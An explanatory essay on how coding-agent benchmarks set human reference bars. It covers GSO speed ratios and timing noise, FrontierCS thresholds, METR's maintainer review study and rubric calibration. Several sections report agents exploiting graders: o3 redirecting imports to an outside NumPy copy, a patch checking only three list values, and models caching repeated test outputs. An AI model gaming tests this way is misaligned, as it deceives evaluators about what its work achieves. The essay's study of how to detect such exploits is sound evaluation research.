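Tasks that ask for faster code have no natural pass mark, since saving 2% of the running time and saving 90% are both improvements. Benchmark makers therefore often time the reference solution and use the result as a target. They can also set targets for image quality, memory use or the number of bytes sent over a network. A submission can do better than the reference, and a surprisingly good result may come from a good idea or from exploiting the evaluator.

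### Speed measured against the human commit

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) built the 102 optimization tasks in *GSO* from the history of ten open-source projects, including the numerical library NumPy and the data-analysis library pandas. They searched for commits (recorded code changes) in which a developer had made the project faster. A language model wrote performance tests for each commit, and the researchers kept those that gave a clear speedup on several tests. The agent gets one performance test and the code as it was before the commit. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PerfAgent* that the grader also has hidden tests that use the same function in other ways. These tests check that the output is still correct and measure how long the code takes to run.

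For each test i, the grader compares the developer's time with the agent's:

sᵢ = (time with the human commit) / (time with the agent's patch)

A value of 1 means that both are equally fast, and 0.5 means that the agent's version takes twice as long. The grader combines the n tests into a harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The agent succeeds if S is at least 0.95 and every correctness check passes. If a task had one test, and the developer had cut its runtime from 12 seconds to 3, the agent would need to cut it to about 3.16 seconds or less. A patch that cut it to 4 seconds would fail, even though the test would run three times as fast as it did with the old code.

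The researchers chose the harmonic mean because other averages let one huge speedup hide a serious slowdown. For example, if a patch makes one test ten times slower (a speedup of 0.1) and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean is √(0.1 × 1000) = 10, a tenfold speedup. The harmonic mean is 2 / (10 + 0.001), or about 0.2. If each test took one second before the patch, running both now takes about ten seconds instead of two, which matches the harmonic mean.

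An agent can get a huge speedup on one test, such as 1,000x, by storing its answer, and Shetty and colleagues found agents making optimizations that could inflate a geometric mean in this way. The harmonic mean limits the benefit but doesn't remove it. With ten tests, a patch that finishes one almost instantly could pass with only 86% of the developer's speed on the other nine.

SWE-fficiency, another optimization benchmark, uses a harmonic mean to combine results across tasks instead of across the tests within one task, so a few very bad results can dominate the total score. A submission that matches the reference on a task gets a ratio of 1, and a very bad result gets the minimum of 0.001. A submission that matched the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks and got the minimum on the last would score 498 / (497 + 1000), or 0.33. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring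 Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the worst ten tasks determined between 58.5% and 82.8% of each submission's score. GPT-5 ranked second of eight submissions on this benchmark and seventh on GSO. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.5 so that any single task had less effect, six of the eight submissions changed rank.

GSO avoids this problem by scoring each task as pass or fail, but this means a patch that reaches 94% of the human result scores the same as one that changes nothing.

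### Why the bar moves with the machine, and how noise blurs it

Running time depends on the machine, so GSO times the human commit and the agent's patch in the same environment. If a new machine runs everything twice as fast, the developer's 3 seconds become 1.5 and the agent's 3.1 become 1.55, but the ratio of the developer's time to the agent's stays at 0.97. Shetty and colleagues tried three machines with 16, 32 and 64 processor cores. The speedups over the old code differed considerably between machines, but the share of tasks on which the agent reached the bar did not, as long as each task had enough resources.

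The ratio stays the same only if a change of machine affects both patches alike. A developer might have used processor instructions that handle many numbers at once, while the agent cut steps from the algorithm. On a processor with better support for those instructions, the developer's version would speed up more. In the replay by Chen and colleagues, one GSO reference patch failed outright because its processor instructions did not work on every machine.

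That replay covered 740 reference patches from three benchmarks, each run 12 times (three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine). On 91 of GSO's 102 tasks, the reference patch was faster than the original code in every run. Of the other 11, four could not be evaluated in at least one run, and on seven the reference patch was slower than the original code at least once.

Only 39 tasks met GSO's entry rule in all 12 replays. The rule requires every selected test to show a speedup of at least 1.2 (or 1.1 on some tasks with few tests), so one test at 1.15 in one replay is usually enough to exclude a task from the 39. A task can fail the rule even if its reference is clearly faster than the old code.

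Noise is more likely to change whether a patch meets the 95% threshold than whether it makes the code faster at all. For a typical GSO task, the reference cut the running time by 54%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points over the 12 replays. Since the remaining running time is about 46% of the original, that deviation is roughly 8% of the remaining time, more than the 5% shortfall GSO allows. Part of the variation comes from differences between machines and should cancel when both patches run on the same one. It is unclear how much remains, but even a small amount can change a verdict near the threshold.

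Suppose, for illustration, that the measured ratio varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 5%. A patch exactly as fast as the developer's would then miss the 0.95 threshold 16% of the time, and a patch 10% slower would pass 16% of the time. Averaging six or seven timings would reduce the standard deviation to about 2% and both error rates to below 1%. A patch whose true ratio is exactly 0.95 would still pass half the time, however many timings were averaged.

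Noise matters most when the human improvement is small. On SWE-Perf, the third benchmark in the replay, the typical reference changed the running time by only 0.03%, and 11 of 140 tasks met the benchmark's own rule every time. Timings were steadier on SWE-Perf than on GSO, but the target is so close to the old code's speed that even small variations can determine whether a patch reaches it.

### GSO's detector

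Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector for patches that pass the correctness tests without a real optimization. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the developer's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria, and asks whether the agent exploited the benchmark. GPT-5 answers several times independently, and the detector uses the majority answer.

On average, the detector flagged 30% of a model's attempts as exploits. The correctness tests had already rejected many of these, but exploits that passed the tests still made up 18% of all attempts, and as many as 30% for some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3. These percentages include patches that were too slow to count as successes. Raising the speed requirement removed most of the exploits, and at the usual 95% threshold the remaining ones made up between 1% and 5% of attempts.

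Even if a model uses exploits on only 1% to 5% of tasks, they can make up a large share of its successes. For a model that passes 12% of tasks, they would account for between a twelfth and two fifths of its score. When GSO's makers first subtracted the successes flagged as exploits, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

One flagged patch came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A data library can return rows much faster if their numbers are consecutive, so the developer's version checks the whole list once. The agent's version checked only the first, middle and last numbers. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those three numbers match a consecutive run from 0 to 4, so the function returned row 3 instead of row 7. The hidden tests included no such list, but a differential test that did would expose the error.

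In another case, o3 left NumPy unoptimized and added a file that Python runs automatically at startup, which made the tests load a different copy of NumPy from elsewhere on the system. The grader then timed code outside the repository, so its comparison with the developer's commit was invalid.

Other verdicts are more debatable. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the results for all 65,536 possible inputs in a table. Unlike the table of three durations in the earlier example, this one gives the right answer for every possible input. GSO's makers objected that the patch replaced a public NumPy function, lost some of its normal features, and sped up only the case that some of the tests used. Those are good reasons to reject the patch in a code review, but a reviewer who cared only about speed and correct values might have accepted the table itself.

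Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. Checking flagged patches helps reduce false alarms but doesn't measure how many exploits the detector misses. Seeing the developer's patch could also bias GPT-5 against a legitimate solution that works very differently.

### The scores so far

In the 2025 GSO paper, the best model reached the human bar on fewer than 5% of tasks with one attempt, and GPT-4o never reached it. The agents could usually write working code, but Claude 4.0, which produced a correct patch on 70% of tasks, rarely produced one that was fast enough. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's update that winter, and by the end of April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41.2% on the official leaderboard.

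In Stanford AIMS Lab's compilation of published *GSO* results, as of July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score at 44.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort with 42.4% and GPT-5.5 with 40.2%. With 102 tasks, the standard error of each score is about five points, so the order of these three could easily be chance. The list doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models may well score higher.

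These are all raw scores. GSO's leaderboard has a separate "Hack-Adjusted" column that penalizes the exploits its detector finds. Subtracting exploits can only lower a score, so a raw score of 44% is best read as an upper limit on the model's score without exploits in that run.

An agent's score against the human bar also depends on how much help it had. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 measurements of which parts of the program took the most time and let it revise its patch up to five times. It reached the bar on 39.2% of tasks, compared with 19.6% for the same model and the same human commits in a standard setup. A score of 39% doesn't place the model at any particular level of human skill either, because the developers had no fixed time limit. To find out how people perform under the agent's conditions, a study would have to give experts equal time.

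### A deleted contribution as the bar

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, released October 2026) sets the bar with code from computer-science research. For all but one of its 48 tasks, it takes the code that researchers published with a paper, deletes the part that implements the paper's main contribution, and asks agents to write something better. The deleted code serves as the private reference. The tasks cover 13 areas, from databases and robotics to cryptography.

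One task comes from a paper on generating video faster. The model's attention step, which takes most of the computing time, compares pieces of the video with one another. The paper's method computes the important comparisons exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that chooses which comparisons to compute and the code that makes the estimates. They left behind empty functions that the rest of the program still calls. The agent can edit only the files that contained the deleted code.

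The agent has five hours and can submit patches during that time. For each patch, a separate program called the judge returns a score on a development set of workloads and the number of workloads that meet each target, but not the reference's score. The agent can't download the original code because it can connect only to the judge and the service that runs the model. At the end, the agent chooses one patch, which the judge grades on a final set that adds new cases, such as different random seeds, database queries or graphs.

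The judge doesn't combine the measurements to decide whether a run passes. For the video task, there are four thresholds:

| Measurement | What it captures | Requirement relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | How long a clip takes | At most 0.96 times the reference's |
| PSNR | Pixel-level accuracy | Within 0.25 decibels |
| SSIM | Similarity of structure | Within 0.01 |
| LPIPS | Perceived difference | Within 0.005 |

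A run has to meet all of its task's thresholds on every workload in the final set.

The reference itself would fail this test, because it can't be 4% faster than its own time. GSO sets its threshold below human performance, so a patch exactly as fast as the developer's has some room for noise. Setting the threshold above human performance helps with tasks built from published papers, because a model that reproduces the published code exactly from memory will normally only tie the reference, which isn't enough to pass.

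The disadvantage is that, unlike in a bug-fixing benchmark, the reference doesn't show that anyone can pass. The deleted code proves that the repository works and that its level of performance is achievable, but not that a better solution exists or can be written within five hours.

Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each of 48 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 28 (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Some of these may be very hard, and others may have thresholds that no solution can meet. Only a passing run would show that a given task's threshold can be met. If the 48 tasks are treated as a random sample, the uncertainty range for the top pass rate is wide, from about 44% to 71%.

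### Why a higher combined score can still fail

Each run also gets a combined score from 0 to 100. Most of the runs that scored higher than the reference still failed, and some that passed scored no higher than the reference. The scoring formula for one task shows how this can happen. The agent has to shrink the memory that a language model keeps of a long article without making it much worse at answering questions about it. The score for each article is 100 times

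(share of questions answered correctly) × (0.75 + 0.25e)

where e depends on speed. It is 0.5 for a solution as fast as the reference and 0.67 for one that is ten times faster. Suppose the reference answers 80% of the questions correctly. Its score is 80 × 0.875 = 70. A solution that is ten times faster but gets only 77% right scores 77 × 0.917, or about 70.6. (The percentages are invented.) The combined score has gone up although the answers got worse, and a separate threshold for accuracy could reject this solution.

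Requiring every workload to pass also means that one bad case fails the whole run. With four measurements on each of eight workloads, a run has to meet 32 requirements. If it had an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only 52% of the time. The real chance would usually be higher because the requirements are related. For example, a method that blurs one clip will probably blur others.

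GPT-6 Astra came closest on the video task. It regularly checked a small sample of its estimates against exact results and used the least computing time that kept the error low. It produced every clip faster than the reference did and was more accurate on average, but two clips missed the image-quality requirements. Most of the other runs were also faster on every clip, but none met all the quality requirements.

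This rule is strict, but if the benchmark averaged the results, agents could sacrifice a few difficult clips for speed on the rest. Someone who generates a particular video doesn't benefit from better quality in other videos. Still, a researcher might reasonably call Astra's method an improvement on the paper, and the pass rate counts it as a failure like any other. Publishing the individual measurements along with the verdict lets readers distinguish such a result from other failures.

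### When an agent beats the human by a wide margin

The human reference is only the solution that somebody wrote and published. It may be far from the fastest one possible, so an agent may be able to beat it by a wide margin without cheating. The exploits on GSO still give some reason to suspect such a result, because returning a stored answer can be thousands of times faster than computing it.

One GSO task asks for a faster way to count the images in a TIFF file, which can hold many images. The developer had added a simple check. OpenAI's o4-mini instead followed the positions stored in the file that lead from one image to the next, without loading the images. The work now grows in proportion to the number of images rather than with its square, as it did under the old method. Shetty and colleagues report a speedup of about 4.2 times on files with several images and describe the approach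 as better than the developer's.

A more striking case comes from Mang and colleagues, whose task concerns private information retrieval, a method for reading one entry of a database without revealing to the server which one. The client keeps a compact summary of the database and has to update part of it after each lookup, which requires one particular value from the server. Asking for that value would reveal the previous lookup, so in the authors' code the server sends the corresponding value for every group of entries, and the client discards nearly all of them.

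The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced this long list with two checksums. The client already has its own version of the list and knows the only two places where it can differ from the server's. Suppose the lists are these, with the differences in the third and fifth places:

```
client:  4  7  1  3  9
server:  4  7  6  3  2
```

The server sends the sum of its values, 22, and a second sum in which it multiplies each value by its position, 58. The client's own sums are 24 and 78. If x and y are the differences in the third and fifth places, then

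x + y = 22 − 24 = −2
3x + 5y = 58 − 78 = −20

The solution is x = 5 and y = −7, so the server's values are 1 + 5 = 6 and 9 − 7 = 2. The client has recovered the value it needs from two numbers, which would be enough even if the list had a million entries. The server learns nothing new, because it computes the same two sums whichever value the client wants. Storage systems use the same principle, with different arithmetic, to rebuild the contents of two failed disks.

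This made every lookup much smaller than in any other passing run. Someone who saw only the byte count might suspect that the agent had found a way around the measurement. The result didn't stand out by pass rate or combined score either, because most agents passed the task and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving. The researchers discovered the idea only by reading the patches.

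A result can also beat the reference without cheating by giving up something the benchmark doesn't measure. In a task to design hardware that decides which network packet to send next, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the highest-scoring circuit. It was faster than the human reference at every size tested, but on the largest test it used more of the chip's basic building blocks than any other passing design. Nobody told the agent to keep the circuit small, so this isn't an exploit. But the circuit also can't grow to the sizes the human reference was meant for, so an engineer who needed a large scheduler would still choose the human version.

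A score above the human bar is stronger evidence of an exploit when honest runs rarely achieve one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 100 are exploits and 900 are honest, and 60 of the exploits and 90 of the honest runs exceed the bar. Exploits therefore make up 60 of the 150 runs above the bar, or 40%. Exceeding the bar raises the probability that a run is an exploit from 10% to 40%, but the run is still more likely to be honest.

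The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Invented situation | Exploits among all runs | Exploits above the bar | Honest runs above the bar | Chance that a run above the bar is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Honest agents have improved | 10% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| Exploits are rarer | 2% | 60% | 10% | 11% |
| The bar is ten times the human speed | 10% | 30% | 0.5% | 87% |

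The second row is probably closer to recent benchmarks than the first. Chen and colleagues found that on 30 of the 39 GSO tasks that passed every replay, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the human commit. Some of those successes may be exploits, but it would be surprising if most were. As agents improve, merely beating the reference becomes weaker evidence of cheating. An extreme margin can still be strong evidence, as in the last row, but only if honest solutions to that task almost never reach it. Honest solutions do sometimes reach extreme margins, as the checksums show.

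A score far above the human's is therefore a reason to inspect the patch rather than reject it. The inspection can start with quick checks, such as whether the grader timed the right code and whether the speedup holds on new data in a fresh process. Shetty and colleagues found that their early tests contained clues that calls would repeat the same input, and some models stored the output, so they removed the clues and repeated the measurements outside the test script. If the gain holds up under checks like these, someone still has to read the code to find out where it comes from. A sample of the lower-scoring patches is also worth reading, because 40 of the 100 exploits in the first row of the table never exceed the bar.

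## Using human code to calibrate reviewers and rubrics

Tests and timers can't show whether a patch is readable, follows a project's conventions, or changes more than it should. Some benchmark makers therefore have a person or a language model review each patch. Reviewers also make mistakes. One way to measure these is to mix the agents' patches with human patches that a project has already accepted. If the reviewers don't know which are which, the share of human patches they accept shows how often they recognise acceptable code.

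Benchmark makers can repair tests that reject the reference solution. They can't repair a reviewer in the same way, but they can use the rate at which the reviewer rejects reference solutions to correct the scores.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

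The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the old repositories, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who or what had written it. They couldn't run the usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

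METR added 47 of the original human patches, chosen at random from the 95 tasks. The projects had merged all of them years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. At least half of the rejected human patches were therefore nearly acceptable, which suggests that the maintainers often disagreed with the earlier decision only about minor changes.

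Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches that had passed the tests, so METR divided their acceptance rates for the agents' patches by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests.

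These figures assume that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. But METR hadn't picked these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than this check indicates.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke existing code or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them could come from the project or the reviewer. Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

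METR also estimated how long a task each model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Because most of the tasks are short, METR considers these figures less reliable than the finding that the tests give a much longer estimate. The evidence that maintainer acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores is weaker still. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

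A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, had no human patches for comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. If half of the patches that pass tests were good and reviewers accepted 68% of the good ones, they would still reject all four 19% of the time, so this result can't show that hardly any passing patches were good.

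### Deriving the correction

Suppose a share q of an agent's patches is good. Reviewers accept good patches at rate a and bad ones at rate b. The acceptance rate that they report, r, is then

r = aq + b(1 − q).

Subtracting b from both sides gives r − b = (a − b)q, so

q = (r − b) / (a − b).

If reviewers never accept a bad patch, b is zero and the formula becomes q = r/a, which is the version METR used. In METR's example, reviewers accept 68% of good patches and 34% of a model's patches, so the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. This means that 50 out of 100 patches would be good, and reviewers would accept 34 of those.

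Epidemiologists use the full formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of a and b. With 47 patches, the standard error of the 68% estimate for a is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or 6.8 points, so the 95% range for a runs from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the corrected score of 50% in METR's example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, even if the 34% is exact. Reviewing all 95 human patches would have narrowed the score's range to about 44% to 58%. Estimating a to within five points would take more than 300 patches.

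METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. If a were 55%, the average gap between tests and maintainers would be about 16 points instead of 24, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30. The gap would disappear if maintainers accepted only 39% of good patches. They accepted about 32 of the 47 human patches, so chance in choosing those 47 could change the gap considerably but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

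The human patches provide no estimate of b, because they are all supposed to be good. Here is how the corrected score in METR's example depends on both rates:

| Bad patches accepted (b) | a = 55% | a = 68% | a = 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 50% | 42% |
| 10% | 53% | 41% | 34% |
| 20% | 40% | 29% | 23% |

If reviewers sometimes accept bad patches, METR's adjusted scores are too high. In METR's study, this could happen only with patches that passed the tests, because the rest were automatically counted as rejected. But patches that pass may still contain bugs that are hard to see. To estimate b, the rate at which reviewers accept bad patches, researchers could give the same reviewers patches with known faults. These could be deliberately broken copies of the reference, or agent patches that a differential test has shown to be wrong.

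*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a model judge with human verdicts on 292 attempted resolutions of merge conflicts, which arise when two developers' changes to the same code can't be combined automatically. The judge accepted 64.6% of the resolutions that people considered acceptable and none of those they considered unacceptable. If it accepted 32% of a new system's resolutions, dividing by 64.6% would give an estimate that about 50% were acceptable. This simple division has better support here than in METR's study, although finding no false acceptances in one sample doesn't prove that b is exactly zero.

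### Whether accepted human patches are a fair yardstick

METR's correction counts every rejection of a human patch as a reviewer's mistake, but some of those rejections may have been right. If 10% of the 47 patches fell short and the maintainers rejected every one that did, they accepted about 76% of the good patches, and the corrected score in the example falls from 50% to 45%. An earlier merge doesn't prove that a patch is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

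Other problems with the comparison make the agents look worse than they are. Human developers had usually revised their patches after maintainers commented on them, while each agent patch was a first attempt. A good first attempt may still contain small flaws that a review would have caught, so maintainers might accept it less often than a good revised patch.

The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, because the patches were already part of their projects. If the maintainers recognised 10 of the 47 and accepted all 10, they would have accepted only 22 of the other 37, or 59%, and a model's 34% would become 57%.

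They may have recognised the agents' patches too, by their style or typical mistakes. Two surveys from October 2026 suggest that this could matter. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept human and AI revisions that had passed the same automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, most of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both kinds. Both surveys record what people say they would do, so they can't show how much recognition affected METR's maintainers.

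Even unprejudiced maintainers may object to different things in human and agent patches. An agent's working fix might include long comments or unnecessary error checks, which give reviewers more reasons to reject it. If reviewers accept 68% of good human patches but only 50% of good agent patches, the 34% acceptance rate in the example implies that 68% of the agent's patches are good, not 50%. Whether verbosity should make a patch "bad" depends partly on the definition, and someone who has to maintain the code might say it should.

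For these effects to explain the whole gap, maintainers would have to reject about 61% of good agent patches, compared with 32% of the human ones. That seems like a lot, especially since they attributed some rejections to functional faults. But the effects could plausibly account for several points of the gap.

METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it points out that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. It doesn't claim that they can't write mergeable code. In its 2025 study, staff estimated that the patches that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours. The estimate is based on only four patches, but it suggests that a rejected patch can still save time.

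METR also notes that it used only part of one benchmark and a single setup for running the agents, and that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more code. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so the results can't show how large the gap is for the leading models of late 2026.

### When the reviewer is a model

A model can review thousands of patches, so sampling error in r almost disappears. Errors in a and b remain, and they may differ from one agent to the next. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good patches from both an old and a new agent, but accepts 20% of the old agent's bad patches and 30% of the new one's, perhaps because the new agent's mistakes look more convincing. Half of each agent's patches are good:

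| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good patches | 50% | 50% |
| Share the judge accepts | 50% | 55% |
| Corrected with the old agent's rates | 50% | 58% |

The new agent seems five points better than the old one when it is no better. The correction increases this error to about eight points because it divides the five points by a − b, which is 0.6 for the old agent.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found errors of this kind in real data. Three model judges reviewed patches from 35 public coding-agent submissions on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Li checked their verdicts against the test results. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. When Li compared pairs of versions, correcting with the older version's error rates increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of the increase may be sampling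 noise in those rates, which the division also magnifies. The test results are also an imperfect standard, because some correct patches fail the tests.

The correction becomes especially unstable when a judge can barely tell good work from bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a − b for a judge of answers to biology questions and found it was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about eleven, so at that point it makes sense to find a better judge or have people label more answers.

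Li recommends having people or tests check a sample of the current outputs of both versions. The same advice applies to METR's use of human patches. Human patches are a convenient source of code that is probably good, but a correction requires the acceptance rate for good patches by the agent under review. Measuring that rate directly would mean independently establishing which of the agent's patches are good, for example by having several maintainers examine a sample and discuss their disagreements.

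### Scoring the reference against a rubric

People who judge patches often disagree because they apply different standards. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study in which reviewers working independently had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they shared a rubric (a written list of criteria), agreement between pairs of reviewers was between 0.53 and 0.84. The two figures use slightly different statistics, but the improvement is large. A rubric can still contain bad criteria, and the reference solution can help find them.

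*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested automatically written rubrics in this way. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the issue and the unfixed repository and wrote yes-or-no criteria, typically ten, each weighted from 1 to 3. The agent never saw the reference patch, though the patch's length determined roughly how many criteria it should write. GPT-5.4 then read the issue and a patch, without running any code, and decided which criteria the patch met. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

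The 500 human reference patches scored 0.814 on average, with a median of 0.880. Only 59 (11.8%) met every criterion, and 47 (9.4%) scored below 0.5. A rule that required full marks would reject 88% of the reference patches.

A reference can fail a criterion because the criterion requires something the task doesn't, because the reference falls short, or because the judge misread the patch. The score is the same in each case, which makes the causes hard to tell apart. Suppose a criterion for the duration library from earlier says that the function "handles text that contains no duration". The maintainer's version returns 0 for such text, and the judge marks the criterion as failed. The criterion could be unnecessary, because the user complained only about spaces. The maintainer's code could be at fault, because returning 0 hides a typo from the user. Or the judge could be wrong, because returning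 0 is a way of handling the text.

There is some evidence for each cause. Among agent patches that passed the tests, those written like the reference scored 0.872 on average and the others 0.777, as one would expect if some criteria describe one particular way to make the change. METR's maintainers wanted changes to about a third of the human patches, which suggests that some references do fall short. Four agents made the same change to a Django setting and nothing else, yet the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

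Random slips spread evenly over all the criteria can't explain the low scores. If reference patches independently failed each of ten equally weighted criteria 18.6% of the time, about 13% would get full marks, close to the actual 11.8%, but only about 0.4% would score below 0.5, compared with the actual 9.4%. Something must therefore go wrong with several criteria at once on certain tasks. Any of the three causes could still be responsible, since one misread line, one wrong assumption by the rubric's author or one weak reference can affect several criteria.

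Repeating the judgment doesn't separate the causes either. When Gerek and colleagues had the judge score 400 patches five times with the same rubrics, a patch's scores typically varied by only about 0.02. With newly written rubrics, the scores differed by about 0.11 on average. The judge is fairly consistent, and the choice of criteria affects the scores more, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake. To find the cause, someone who knows the project would have to read the failed criteria, starting with the 47 references that scored below 0.5.

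It would also be a mistake to divide every rubric score by the references' average of 0.814, as METR divided acceptance rates by 0.68. Agent patches that passed the tests averaged 0.836, so their corrected score would be 103%. These patches probably score higher than the references partly because agents solve easier tasks more often. As with over-strict tests, the references can also do well on a rubric that marks down other correct solutions.

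A high score for the reference is even weaker evidence that a rubric catches bad patches. One agent patch for Astropy contained a badly indented line that stopped the code from loading, yet it scored 0.943. Like a human reviewer, a rubric needs to be tested on its own set of known-bad examples.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial benchmark that uses such examples. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and rubrics for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Each author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric wrongly rejects it, and a deliberately wrong or incomplete one, to check whether the rubric wrongly accepts it. Four more solutions are meant to earn different scores, to test whether the rubric separates mediocre work from good work. Cognition says that its benchmark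 misclassifies 81% fewer solutions than others, but this is the company's own figure for its product.

These checks depend on the author's idea of a valid solution. In one task, agents must send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the rubric fails the patch because the two could diverge if someone later changes the function. The objection is reasonable, but another maintainer might have accepted the patch with a comment. Giving the patch to several maintainers who haven't seen the rubric would show how many would block it.

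## Measuring people fairly on coding tasks

A project's history rarely shows how much work a reference solution took. If a user reports a bug on 3 March and the project merges a fix on 24 March, the fix might have taken twenty minutes of programming or forty hours. The author may also have known the project for years and revised the patch after review, advantages that an outside engineer given the same issue wouldn't have.

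A human baseline measures people directly, but the result depends on who takes part, whether they know the code, how long they have, how they are paid and which tools they can use. It also depends on whether they see test results, how many attempts they get and what counts as success. Changing any of these can make the same model look better or worse than people.

### Who takes part, and how well they know the code

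Researchers often measure whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a test of general mental abilities, but nearly everyone in it would fail to fix a bug in Django, so a model could beat the average person by fixing a single one. Coding studies therefore recruit programmers, and "human level" in those studies means the level of the particular programmers they recruited.

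Some researchers use records of programmers' past work. For *EvoCodeBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) submitted models' solutions to 100 recent problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The site reports what share of human submissions each accepted solution beats in running time and memory use. This compares a model with far more people than a study could afford to pay, but it ranks only the finished programs. Someone who needed ten minutes gets the same rank as someone who needed two days if their programs run equally fast. People who gave up without submitting anything don't appear, and a submission doesn't show whether its author copied it or had help from a model.

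METR pays people to attempt tasks and records how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used tasks from HCAST, a suite covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The chosen tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. The participants were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating.

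Of about 460 attempts, 286 succeeded (62%). The paper's main text gives 558 attempts for HCAST and another suite together, with the same 286 successes (51%). The researchers took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length that the model completes half the time.

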